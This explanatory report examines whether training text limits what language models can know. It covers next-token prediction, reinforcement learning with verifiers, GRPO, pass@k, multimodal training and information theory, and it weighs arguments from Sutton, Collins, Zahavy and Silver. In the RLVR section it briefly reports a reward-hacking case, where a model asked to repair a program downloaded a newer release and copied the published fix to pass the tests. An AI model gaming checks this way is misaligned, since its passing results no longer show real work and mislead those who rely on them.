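# Whether training text limits what an AI can know

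## What the question means and how these models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets most of its abilities by learning to predict text that people have already written. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The question is whether a model can come to know anything that its training text, the written material it learns from, does not convey. The answer is complicated because developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade, and they feed many models images, video and sound along with the text.

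A model's training text might lack a stranger's birthday, a theorem nobody has proved, the method for solving a puzzle invented last week, or the look of a particular fabric in evening light.

The stranger's birthday is a contingent fact, meaning that it could have been otherwise and somebody has to observe or report it. A model cannot work it out by reasoning alone. If neither the training text nor the user's question contains the date or anything that points to it, the model can only guess, and a guess at the day and month is right about once in 365 tries. It is therefore close to trivially true that text limits which of these facts a text-only model can know. The open question is how well a model learns the facts that its text does contain, which depends heavily on how often the text states them.

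The theorem is a derivable truth, meaning that it follows from what is already given. A textbook that states the axioms has, in a sense, already fixed every theorem that follows from them. But the text lacks the proof, which may be thousands of steps long, so any limit here would be a limit on the search for a proof. The puzzle similarly comes with rules that determine which solutions work, but the solver needs a skill that succeeds on one instance after another. The two belong together because the right answer follows from material the model already has, and because a mechanical check can often confirm it.

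Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, made nearly the same distinction between "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody could work out from the training data, and systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic. They proved that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a certain rate. They found no comparable statistical reason for errors in arithmetic.

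Knowing how the fabric looks is perceptual knowledge, which covers how things look, sound, feel or move. Text can carry a fair amount of it. For example, someone may have written that green velvet goes nearly black at dusk while the folds keep a dull sheen. A reader of that sentence can say whether the cloth is darker at dusk than at noon, but will probably fail to pick it out from two similar swatches. The limit here is a matter of degree and depends on how much of a thing's look words can convey.

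### What "know" means here

In this report, a model knows something when it reliably gives correct answers about it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Even if one of these answers had been right, the model would not have known the birthday, because its answer changed from one attempt to the next. The same test applies to skills, so a model knows how to solve the new puzzle if it solves fresh instances of it most of the time.

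Philosophers usually require more for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the contrast between knowledge and mere true opinion back to Plato, and the difference is usually said to be justification, meaning good grounds for the belief. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that words such as "knowledge" and "justification" are normative, since they have consequences for what people ought to believe. A long record of right answers may entitle people to rely on a model without settling whether the model has grounds of its own, or beliefs at all. This report uses the thinner definition, which leaves those questions aside, because the dispute about training text is mostly about what models can get right, and experiments can test that.

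### Predicting the next token

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each position the model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters so that this token would have received a higher probability. Written out, it minimises the average over all positions t of

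−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. A model that gave the actual token a probability of one half pays a penalty of 0.69 at that position; at one in a hundred the penalty is 4.6. Suppose the text reads "she was born in March". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the twelve months pays about 2.5 for the last word, and it pays less once its parameters have shifted toward March after that particular name.

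The formula counts a false sentence exactly as much as a true one, and a model learns facts only so far as they help it predict text. The formula also does not separate facts from skills. For example, being able to calculate helps a model predict the last line of a worked calculation.

The outcome is the base model, which is the model before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the distribution of the language in its data, and they warn against making much of the word "autocomplete". Mathematically, any probability distribution over whole documents can be broken down into probabilities for one word after another, and people also speak one word at a time. This seems right, so any limit on what the model can know would have to come from the data, the size of the network or how well the training works, rather than from predicting one token at a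 time.

Models now usually go through several more stages of training after pre-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes pre-training, mid-training, a stage for longer inputs, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but uses narrower, chosen data. For the Chinese company Xiaomi's MiMo models, this data included records of agents working on coding, research and visual tasks. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the aim was to widen the range of things the models would try during the reinforcement learning that followed. A "base model" in an experiment may therefore already have been trained on many worked solutions, which matters when measuring what reinforcement learning added.

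### Trial and error with a checker

Developers were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful, scoring answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a plain verification function and gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An RLVR verification function checks answers automatically, for example by comparing them with an answer key, running unit tests on software, or checking formal proofs.

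*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the loop in a simple form:

1. The model receives a prompt, say a competition problem in mathematics whose answer is a number.
2. It writes 16 complete attempts, called rollouts. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. The verifier compares each final answer with the stored one. For programming problems it runs the code against test cases.
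4. Each rollout receives a reward for a correct answer, and DeepSeek added one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
5. An update to the parameters makes the better rollouts in the group more probable and the worse ones less probable.

DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step, starting from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked examples. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Xiaomi's 2026 run used the same group size with 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 rollouts, per step.

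Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r], with r = V(x, y) equal to 0 or 1

θ is the model's parameters, x is a prompt from the training set, y is a rollout the model produces for x, and V is the verifier. The expression contains no human-written solution. The model learns from its own rollouts and the single score V gives each one, and V does not supply a correct solution.

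The method therefore needs tasks with a dependable check, which rules out most essays and most advice. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists as an advantage that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That is fair for proof checkers but too confident for software tests. Xiaomi's engineers found that a model asked to repair an old version of a program sometimes downloaded a newer release and copied the published fix, which can pass every test. A reward shows only that an answer passed the check, so the model may not have worked it out.

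### From rewards to an update

The most common rule for turning rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model should be doing at each point. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each rollout with the others in its group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

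Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the parameters move so as to increase the average over prompts of

(1/G) · Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of rollout i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping this ratio to a band around 1 removes the incentive to change the model too much in one step. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. When only final answers are rewarded, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so useless detours in a correct rollout get as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

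If 2 of the 16 rollouts in a group are correct, and correct rollouts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the 14 wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The update therefore pushes the model toward each correct rollout more strongly than it pushes it away from each wrong one.

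If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The formula would divide zero by zero, but in practice the advantage counts as zero.) Xiaomi's training software discards both kinds of group.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how strongly a group of G rollouts updates the model. If k of the rollouts are correct, the update points from the average wrong rollout toward the average correct one, scaled by √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is 0.33 for 2 correct out of 16 and reaches its maximum, 0.5, for an even split. They also give the probability that a group's rollouts are all correct or all wrong, in which case the group provides no training signal. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With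 groups of 16, about 44% of groups provide no signal at a success rate of 5%, and about 98% provide none at a success rate of 0.1%.

Much of the disagreement about RLVR starts from this arithmetic. If a model never produces a proof that the checker accepts, practising on that theorem alone will not help, however long the training runs. Practice on other problems might still change the model enough for it to find an accepted proof, which the formula for a single group does not rule out.

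### Counting successes with pass@k

To find out what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it does on a typical try, researchers let it try many times. For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Averaged over a test set, it gives the share of problems that the model solves within k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

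pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that plugging in an estimated p gives results that are too low on average, and proposed a better estimator. Draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of 50 correct samples out of 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and pass@10 comes to about 0.95, where the plug-in formula would give 0.94. For the earlier group with 2 correct out of 16, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is already 0.77.

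A high pass@k is weaker than knowledge, if knowledge means reliably giving correct answers. A program that names random dates has an even chance of hitting a stranger's birthday at least once in 253 tries, without any information about the stranger. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that in mathematics a rollout can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so they checked samples of the reasoning by hand. Code is much less likely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Researchers disagree about what a high score at large k shows about a model.

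### How images and sound get in

A language model's first layer replaces each text token with an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on such lists. The sequence can therefore include, alongside the text, any other data that a program can convert into lists of the same length.

The simplest way to prepare an image for a model is to cut it into squares. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A single learned linear map converts the 588 colour values in each patch into one embedding. Sound can be processed similarly. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 4 12B slices a recording into 40-millisecond frames, each with 640 measurements of the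 sound wave, and maps every frame to an embedding, so one second of speech takes up 25 places in the sequence. In Xiaomi's models, a separate network first describes each frame of sound with 20 entries from learned codebooks. These entries are tokens in the literal sense. Another network then packs four frames into one embedding.

There are two main ways to build a model that takes images. Developers can start with a finished language model, attach a vision encoder (a separate network already trained to turn images into useful vectors), and train a connector that maps the encoder's output into the language model's embeddings. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) places LLaVA among the early systems of this kind. The other way is native multimodal training, in which one model learns from the start on text together with images, video or sound. In an attached design, the model learns how people use the word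 "velvet" from text alone before it receives any images, whereas in native training, words and pictures shape the same parameters throughout.

Whether a model has a separate vision encoder is a different question from when images enter its training. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare designs. Among models trained from scratch, those with a vision encoder and those that took in raw image patches reached about the same prediction loss with the same amount of compute, though raw patches had a slight edge in small models. This result is about efficiency, and prediction loss is a poor guide to whether a model could recognise the fabric.

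Many current systems fall between the two. Xiaomi trained its smaller model on 26 trillion tokens of text alone and then on 22 trillion tokens of mixed text, images, video and sound. The split for its larger model was 27 trillion to 3 trillion. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models whose vision and audio encoders stay frozen during pre-training while the language model learns to use their output.

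What the model has to predict also matters. In the native training that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, only text tokens count toward the loss, so the model never has to predict an image patch, and pictures shape it only as far as they help predict the surrounding words. The experiments in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) instead combined next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images, which trains a model to recover pictures from noise. For the fabric in evening light, this difference could matter more than how early pictures enter training, because training a model to predict only text does little to make it retain a sheen that no caption mentions.

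## The view that a model cannot know more than its text conveys

The simplest version of this view is that a language model can rearrange and summarise what people wrote but cannot know anything their writing leaves out. This is almost self-evident for contingent facts such as the stranger's birthday. It becomes controversial when people extend it to theorems, skills and scientific theories. Their arguments come from reinforcement learning, information theory, the sociology of science and the history of physics.

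### Imitation and novelty

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for work on reinforcement learning, made one such argument in the talk "AI Creativity and Discovery", posted on 31 May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argued that generative models learn from huge numbers of examples and produce outputs that resemble them, so a good output usually owes its quality to the examples. He argued that a truly novel output departs from the examples, and nothing in the training makes that departure good. In answers to factual questions, people call such departures hallucinations. Sutton borrowed an old joke about a research paper that is both novel and good, except that "the parts that are good are not novel" and the novel parts are not good.

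Under this argument, a model that samples at random will sometimes produce something both new and good by luck. Sutton argues that a pure imitator cannot tell this output from the rest, so the novelty "flickers away and is lost". For Sutton, discovery requires generating options, testing them and keeping what works, so a lucky output that the model cannot identify as good is not yet knowledge.

Sutton exempts systems that have a way to evaluate what they produce, and calls them "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaZero, which taught itself chess; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; AlphaProof, which proves theorems; and the programming agent Claude Code. The evaluation can come from a checkmate, a valid proof, a program that runs, or a person who picks the best of several images.

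This exemption is large because most leading chatbots have been through RLVR, and many can run code and check their work. The argument therefore applies more to base models than to the products people use. How much the evaluation adds is disputed, since some experiments suggest that RLVR models mostly stay within what their base models could already produce. The Decoder also notes that nobody knows how far the approach extends beyond programming, games and other tasks with a clear test.

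Even for pure imitators, though, it is not obvious that the output can be no better than the examples.

### Outplaying every player in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to play chess by predicting the next character in records of human games. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

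The improvement appeared only when the researchers sampled moves at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. At τ = 1, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every player is equally likely to have faced each position, such a model cannot beat the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always plays the most common move.

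Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the others split evenly among four different blunders. A model that imitates these players exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 raises this to 64%, and τ = 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%. Low temperature works like a vote among the players, and the best move wins even though most players missed it. If 60% of the players had made the same blunder, the model would make it almost every time at low temperature.

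So averaging helps when players make different errors and hurts when they make the same ones. More exactly, a low enough temperature lets the model beat every player if and only if always choosing the most probable move scores better, on average over positions, than the best player does. This probably explains why the third model failed. In positions common enough to measure, the players' choices varied less as the rating ceiling rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, which averaging can remove. They suggest that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way, and averaging cannot supply understanding that all the players lack.

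Zhang and colleagues write that the effect gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Their result refutes the idea that a model cannot outperform the best author in its data. It does little to undermine Sutton's claim about novelty, because the model wins by playing moves that many weak players would also have chosen.

Later work by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, comes closer to novelty. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Taking the majority answer does not help when non-experts share a misconception. The model could still become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough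 experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, because correct statements then outnumbered the misconceptions.

Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, but none knows both. The model had learned nearly all the single facts. It answered 34% of the combined questions correctly, against 20% for guessing from simple patterns of co-occurrence, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. No document stated these answers, but the text as a whole implied them, so a defender of the view can revise it to say that a model cannot know more than its text *as a whole* conveys.

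### The data-processing inequality

Information theory offers a precise version of that claim. Let W be the state of the world, D the training text and M the finished model. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof takes two lines. The information that text and model together carry about the world splits in two ways:

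I(W; D) + I(W; M | D) = I(W; M) + I(W; D | M)

Given the text, the model provides no further information about the world, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

A birthday that could fall on any of 365 days with equal probability carries about 8.5 bits of uncertainty. Text that gives only the month removes about 3.6 bits on average and leaves 4.9. Training longer, using a bigger network, or training on new text the model writes cannot recover the rest. Neither can the random numbers used in training, since they are unrelated to the birthday.

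The bound allows a model to know everything the text implies, including what no author noticed. It holds only if the text is the only channel from the world to the model. A photograph, a user's question or the answer key in RLVR is another channel, so D must include that material for the inequality to apply. With those qualifications, I think the argument is correct about contingent facts.

The data processing inequality does not limit what a model can know about derivable truths. Suppose a text describes 8051 as the product of two primes. Those primes are 83 and 97 whatever the world is like, so there is no uncertainty about them for mutual information to measure. Both sides of the inequality are therefore zero, whether or not the model can factor numbers.

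A person who reads the number 8051 usually does not know its factors. Dividing by one prime after another finds 83 on the 23rd try. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Either way, the person learns something new without receiving any new evidence about the world. No known method would finish factoring a thousand-digit product of two large primes on any existing computer, even though that number also fully determines its factors.

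### Information for a reasoner with limited time

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. Their main example is AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, but running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips produces a network with megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy. The finished network adds almost nothing to the short program for an observer with unlimited computation, but a great deal for any other observer.

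They propose a measure for observers with limited time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, take the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can usefully extract. The second term, evaluated at P*, measures the part that still looks random to that learner. A long string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, since no program can compress it much. An endlessly repeated pattern also has very little, since a tiny program can generate all of it.

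Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned the pattern quickly and then had nothing more to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computation and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, since each is one of just 256 possibilities, so the length of a rule is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from the rule's output.

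The order of a text can matter for the same reason. A model that reads two primes followed by their product has to learn multiplication, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring. In classical theory, both orders contain the same amount of information. In an experiment with chess game records, models given the final position before the moves predicted the data less well but learned more structure than models given the moves first.

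The result hardest to reconcile with the view that a model cannot know more than its text conveys is that a model can learn skills the source of its data never used, because predicting text can require more skill than producing it. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name on the last page has to work it out from those clues. Finzi and colleagues, who take this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, built a simple mathematical version. A program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and then hid part of the table. The program only had to look up the table, but the trained model also learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence itself.

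These results do not establish how much a particular model will learn. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts and does not guarantee that the structure will help with a given task. Their proofs also assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography but remains unproven.

Computation does not remove the limit on contingent facts either. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulator of market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulator, even though every simulated crisis follows from the simulator's code. The model learns what follows from the simulator's assumptions, but whether real markets fit those assumptions is a contingent question that running the simulator longer will not answer.

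### Knowledge that scientists never write down

The sociologist of science Harry Collins (2026), in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, doubts that text holds the most important scientific knowledge. Collins places human intelligence in groups rather than individual brains. English exists because a society speaks it, and a physicist becomes a physicist by spending years among other physicists. At the frontier of science, such a group decides what to look for and what counts as a result, and it invents words for problems nobody foresaw. Collins gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that people credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON started from data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise.

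In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) report that Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor wrote the paper, and one respondent called it professionally done. The physicists still declined to follow it up, for reasons such as its style, its unfamiliar author and journal, and its resemblance to many earlier attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements largely through conversation within closed groups, which language models "cannot or do not currently access".

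What physicists tell each other over lunch is contingent and mostly unrecorded, so the data-processing inequality applies fully to this gap in a model's knowledge. But transcripts of laboratory meetings would narrow the gap, because it lies in the record rather than in the kind of system that learns from it. Some of the physicists' reasons also leave written traces, such as an author's publication record or a journal whose authors mostly cite each other.

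Collins also concedes that in a closed domain, where the rules are fixed or people have already agreed on what the data are, computers can make discoveries that humans have not made, including some that humans could not make for lack of speed or endurance. Collins counts chess, Go, mathematical problems and protein folding among these domains, and extends the concession to what Collins calls "hypernormal" science, such as molecular biology, in which researchers no longer disagree about the basic entities and procedures. The concession covers much the same ground as Sutton's exemption and includes AI proofs of open mathematical problems.

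Collins and Thorne go further when they explain why models improve. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show with three doors. About a year later, language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having written about the failure, or to manual fixes, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which models and a panel of humans gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way. But better reasoning would also let the models catch up, so their doing so would not show which explanation is right. Telling the two apart requires a steady supply of puzzles that nobody has discussed yet.

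The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. Collins prefers to say that scientists "established" Kepler's laws, which makes a community's agreement part of the achievement. By that definition, neither a model nor a person working alone can do frontier science. If knowing means reliably giving correct answers, a model could know something before anyone agreed with it. It could also coin a term, although only scientists could bring it into use. I therefore find Collins more convincing on how science certifies knowledge than on what a model can get right.

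### The leap to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind grants that models can handle proofs but asks where the axioms come from. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause or a new rule that would explain it. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that scientific invention requires.

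Zahavy uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as a case study, arguing that induction could not have produced it because the old theory's predictions were already almost entirely accurate. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's gravitational and inertial mass are equal. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction needs axioms to start from. Einstein got the crucial axiom by imagining an observer in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and concluding that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

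Zahavy anticipates the objection that a model might prefer a simpler theory that unified gravity and inertia. Zahavy answers that a system seeking simplicity would probably have added the missing planet, because curved space complicates the theory before simplifying it. Zahavy accepts that a current model, given Einstein's assumptions of 1915, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving models simulated worlds in which they can act, but this belongs to a separate argument about meaning and the senses.

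The history shows that data alone did not force the theory on anyone, but it does not show that text lacked what Einstein needed. Physicists had written for centuries that all bodies fall alike, and Zahavy agrees that a model could find the conflict between Newton's physics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism by searching the literature. The literature lacked the step from these materials to a new principle. The argument is therefore about how well models search for explanations, and Zahavy offers no proof that they cannot find them. Zahavy's paper cites the ARC-AGI benchmark, whose puzzles require inferring a hidden rule from a few examples, as a test that already calls for an abductive leap. Leading models now solve most of those puzzles. Despite its pessimistic title, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes abduction in language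 models as "poorly understood", which is more cautious than calling them structurally incapable of it.

Researchers have begun to study this question by training models only on old text. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a model trained on writing from before 1900. Its developer gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics books. Another team's model, with a training cutoff of 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, a sign that later text had leaked into its training data. Such leaks would make a success hard to interpret.

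The failures are hard to interpret too. The pre-1900 model failed even though its developer had also given it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which supplied a large part of the leap. That suggests a generally weak model more than a specific inability to form hypotheses. In an experiment described in the same article, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, wrong law for each system. The data contained enough information to find the correct law, so the failure came from how the model learned.

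## The view that trial and error with a checker adds knowledge

A person with a wrong law of gravity can test it by predicting where a planet will be next month and then looking. Pre-training gives a model no such opportunity, because it corrects the model only against more text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems now need to act, observe what happens and learn from the result. Silver is the first author of the paper that introduced AlphaZero, and Sutton made a similar case against pure imitation in his 2026 talk.

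They accept that human data gave language models a breadth that earlier systems lacked, but they argue that it runs out. In mathematics, programming and science, they write, developers have used up or will soon use up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and what is left does not include theorems nobody has proved. They conclude that new data has to come from the system's own attempts and get harder as the system improves, since any fixed method of producing practice material soon becomes too easy. Their example in mathematics is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

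Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure what actually happened. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the system cannot discover a plan that the expert undervalues. A person can still give a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. A pastry chef's approval of the recipe before anyone bakes it would not be grounded.

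Silver and Sutton also claim that training on human data and human judgement prevents systems from exceeding existing human knowledge. This is too strong as a general rule, because small chess models trained without any reward have outplayed everyone in their training data. However, those models won by averaging out human mistakes, which AlphaZero could not have done because it had no human moves to learn from.

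### What AlphaZero started with

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero no knowledge of chess except the rules. AlphaZero used them to determine which moves were legal, to look ahead by working out the position after each move, and to score every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. The rules are a perfect verifier because they define winning as checkmate.

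AlphaZero trained without human games. It also lacked the hand-written advice on things like piece values and king safety that was built into Stockfish, then a champion chess program. AlphaZero's network started with random parameters, so it played its first games almost at random.

For each position the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search then explores possible continuations and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (+1, 0 or −1), training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

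(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, the second pulls the network's first guess toward the moves the search favored, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network thus learns to guess immediately what it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 to learn from them. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, and in their match the finished program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its advantage came from judgement rather than speed. The full chess run took about 44 million games, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025).

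During training, AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human openings by itself. Centuries of chess writing had recorded these openings, but they could be worked out from the rules alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that the writing had missed. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns behind its plans, and kept those that contained information absent from human games and could be taught to another network. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters studied such examples and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often. The study was small and measured success by agreement with AlphaZero, but it is good evidence that self-play produced chess knowledge that people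 lacked and could use.

It is less clear how far the example applies to language models. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, so although the method was general, each network was specialized for one game. Silver and Sutton themselves say that systems of this kind never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems. AlphaZero also had two advantages that ordinary RLVR lacks. Its search provided a target for every move, and its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was. A language model usually gets one score at the end of a long rollout, on a problem that may be far too hard for it.

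### What each kind of checker can tell a model

A checker can convey a contingent fact only if its verdict depends on that fact. This condition distinguishes between checkers that people often group together.

An answer key is another form of human text. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so the key only helps the model recognise a right answer when it produces one. For a question about somebody's birthday, the key does contain a fact that doesn't follow from the question, and reinforcement learning can in principle teach it to the model. But somebody had to write the date down first, and the model would learn it very slowly because random guesses would rarely earn a reward, whereas one sentence of training text could have stated the date.

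Unit tests usually mix derivable and contingent truths. Whether a sorting program puts numbers in order follows from its code, so a test of this helps a model find a derivable truth. A test that a bank's software rounds half a cent upward also conveys a contingent fact about that bank. A model that fails this test often enough can learn the rounding convention even if no document mentions it, although a programmer had to know the convention to write the test.

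A proof checker's verdicts follow from the axioms and the rules of logic, so they reveal no contingent facts, such as a person's birthday. But the checker can pick out a valid proof among many invalid ones, and AI systems have used such checks in solving open mathematical problems.

An agent can learn whatever facts people have built into a simulator. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent for designing a material that shows high tensile strength in a simulation. The program would contain measurements of real materials, and the agent could learn some of these, including any errors. But as with the simulator of market crises, more practice cannot reveal where the equations differ from reality. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules define the game.

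Of these five checkers, only a physical experiment can give a model a contingent fact that no person already knew. If an agent designs a beam and a laboratory loads it until it breaks, the result depends on the metal. Silver and Sutton's examples include a user's resting heart rate and measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. They concede that such experience arrives slowly, since nobody can complete a drug trial overnight.

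With only a pass/fail reward, the agent would learn that the beam failed, but not where, when or under what load, even though the instruments recorded all three. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from these observations too, by building a "world model" that predicts the consequences of their actions and correcting it when a prediction is wrong. Their proposal is broader than RLVR, so evidence about RLVR tests only part of it.

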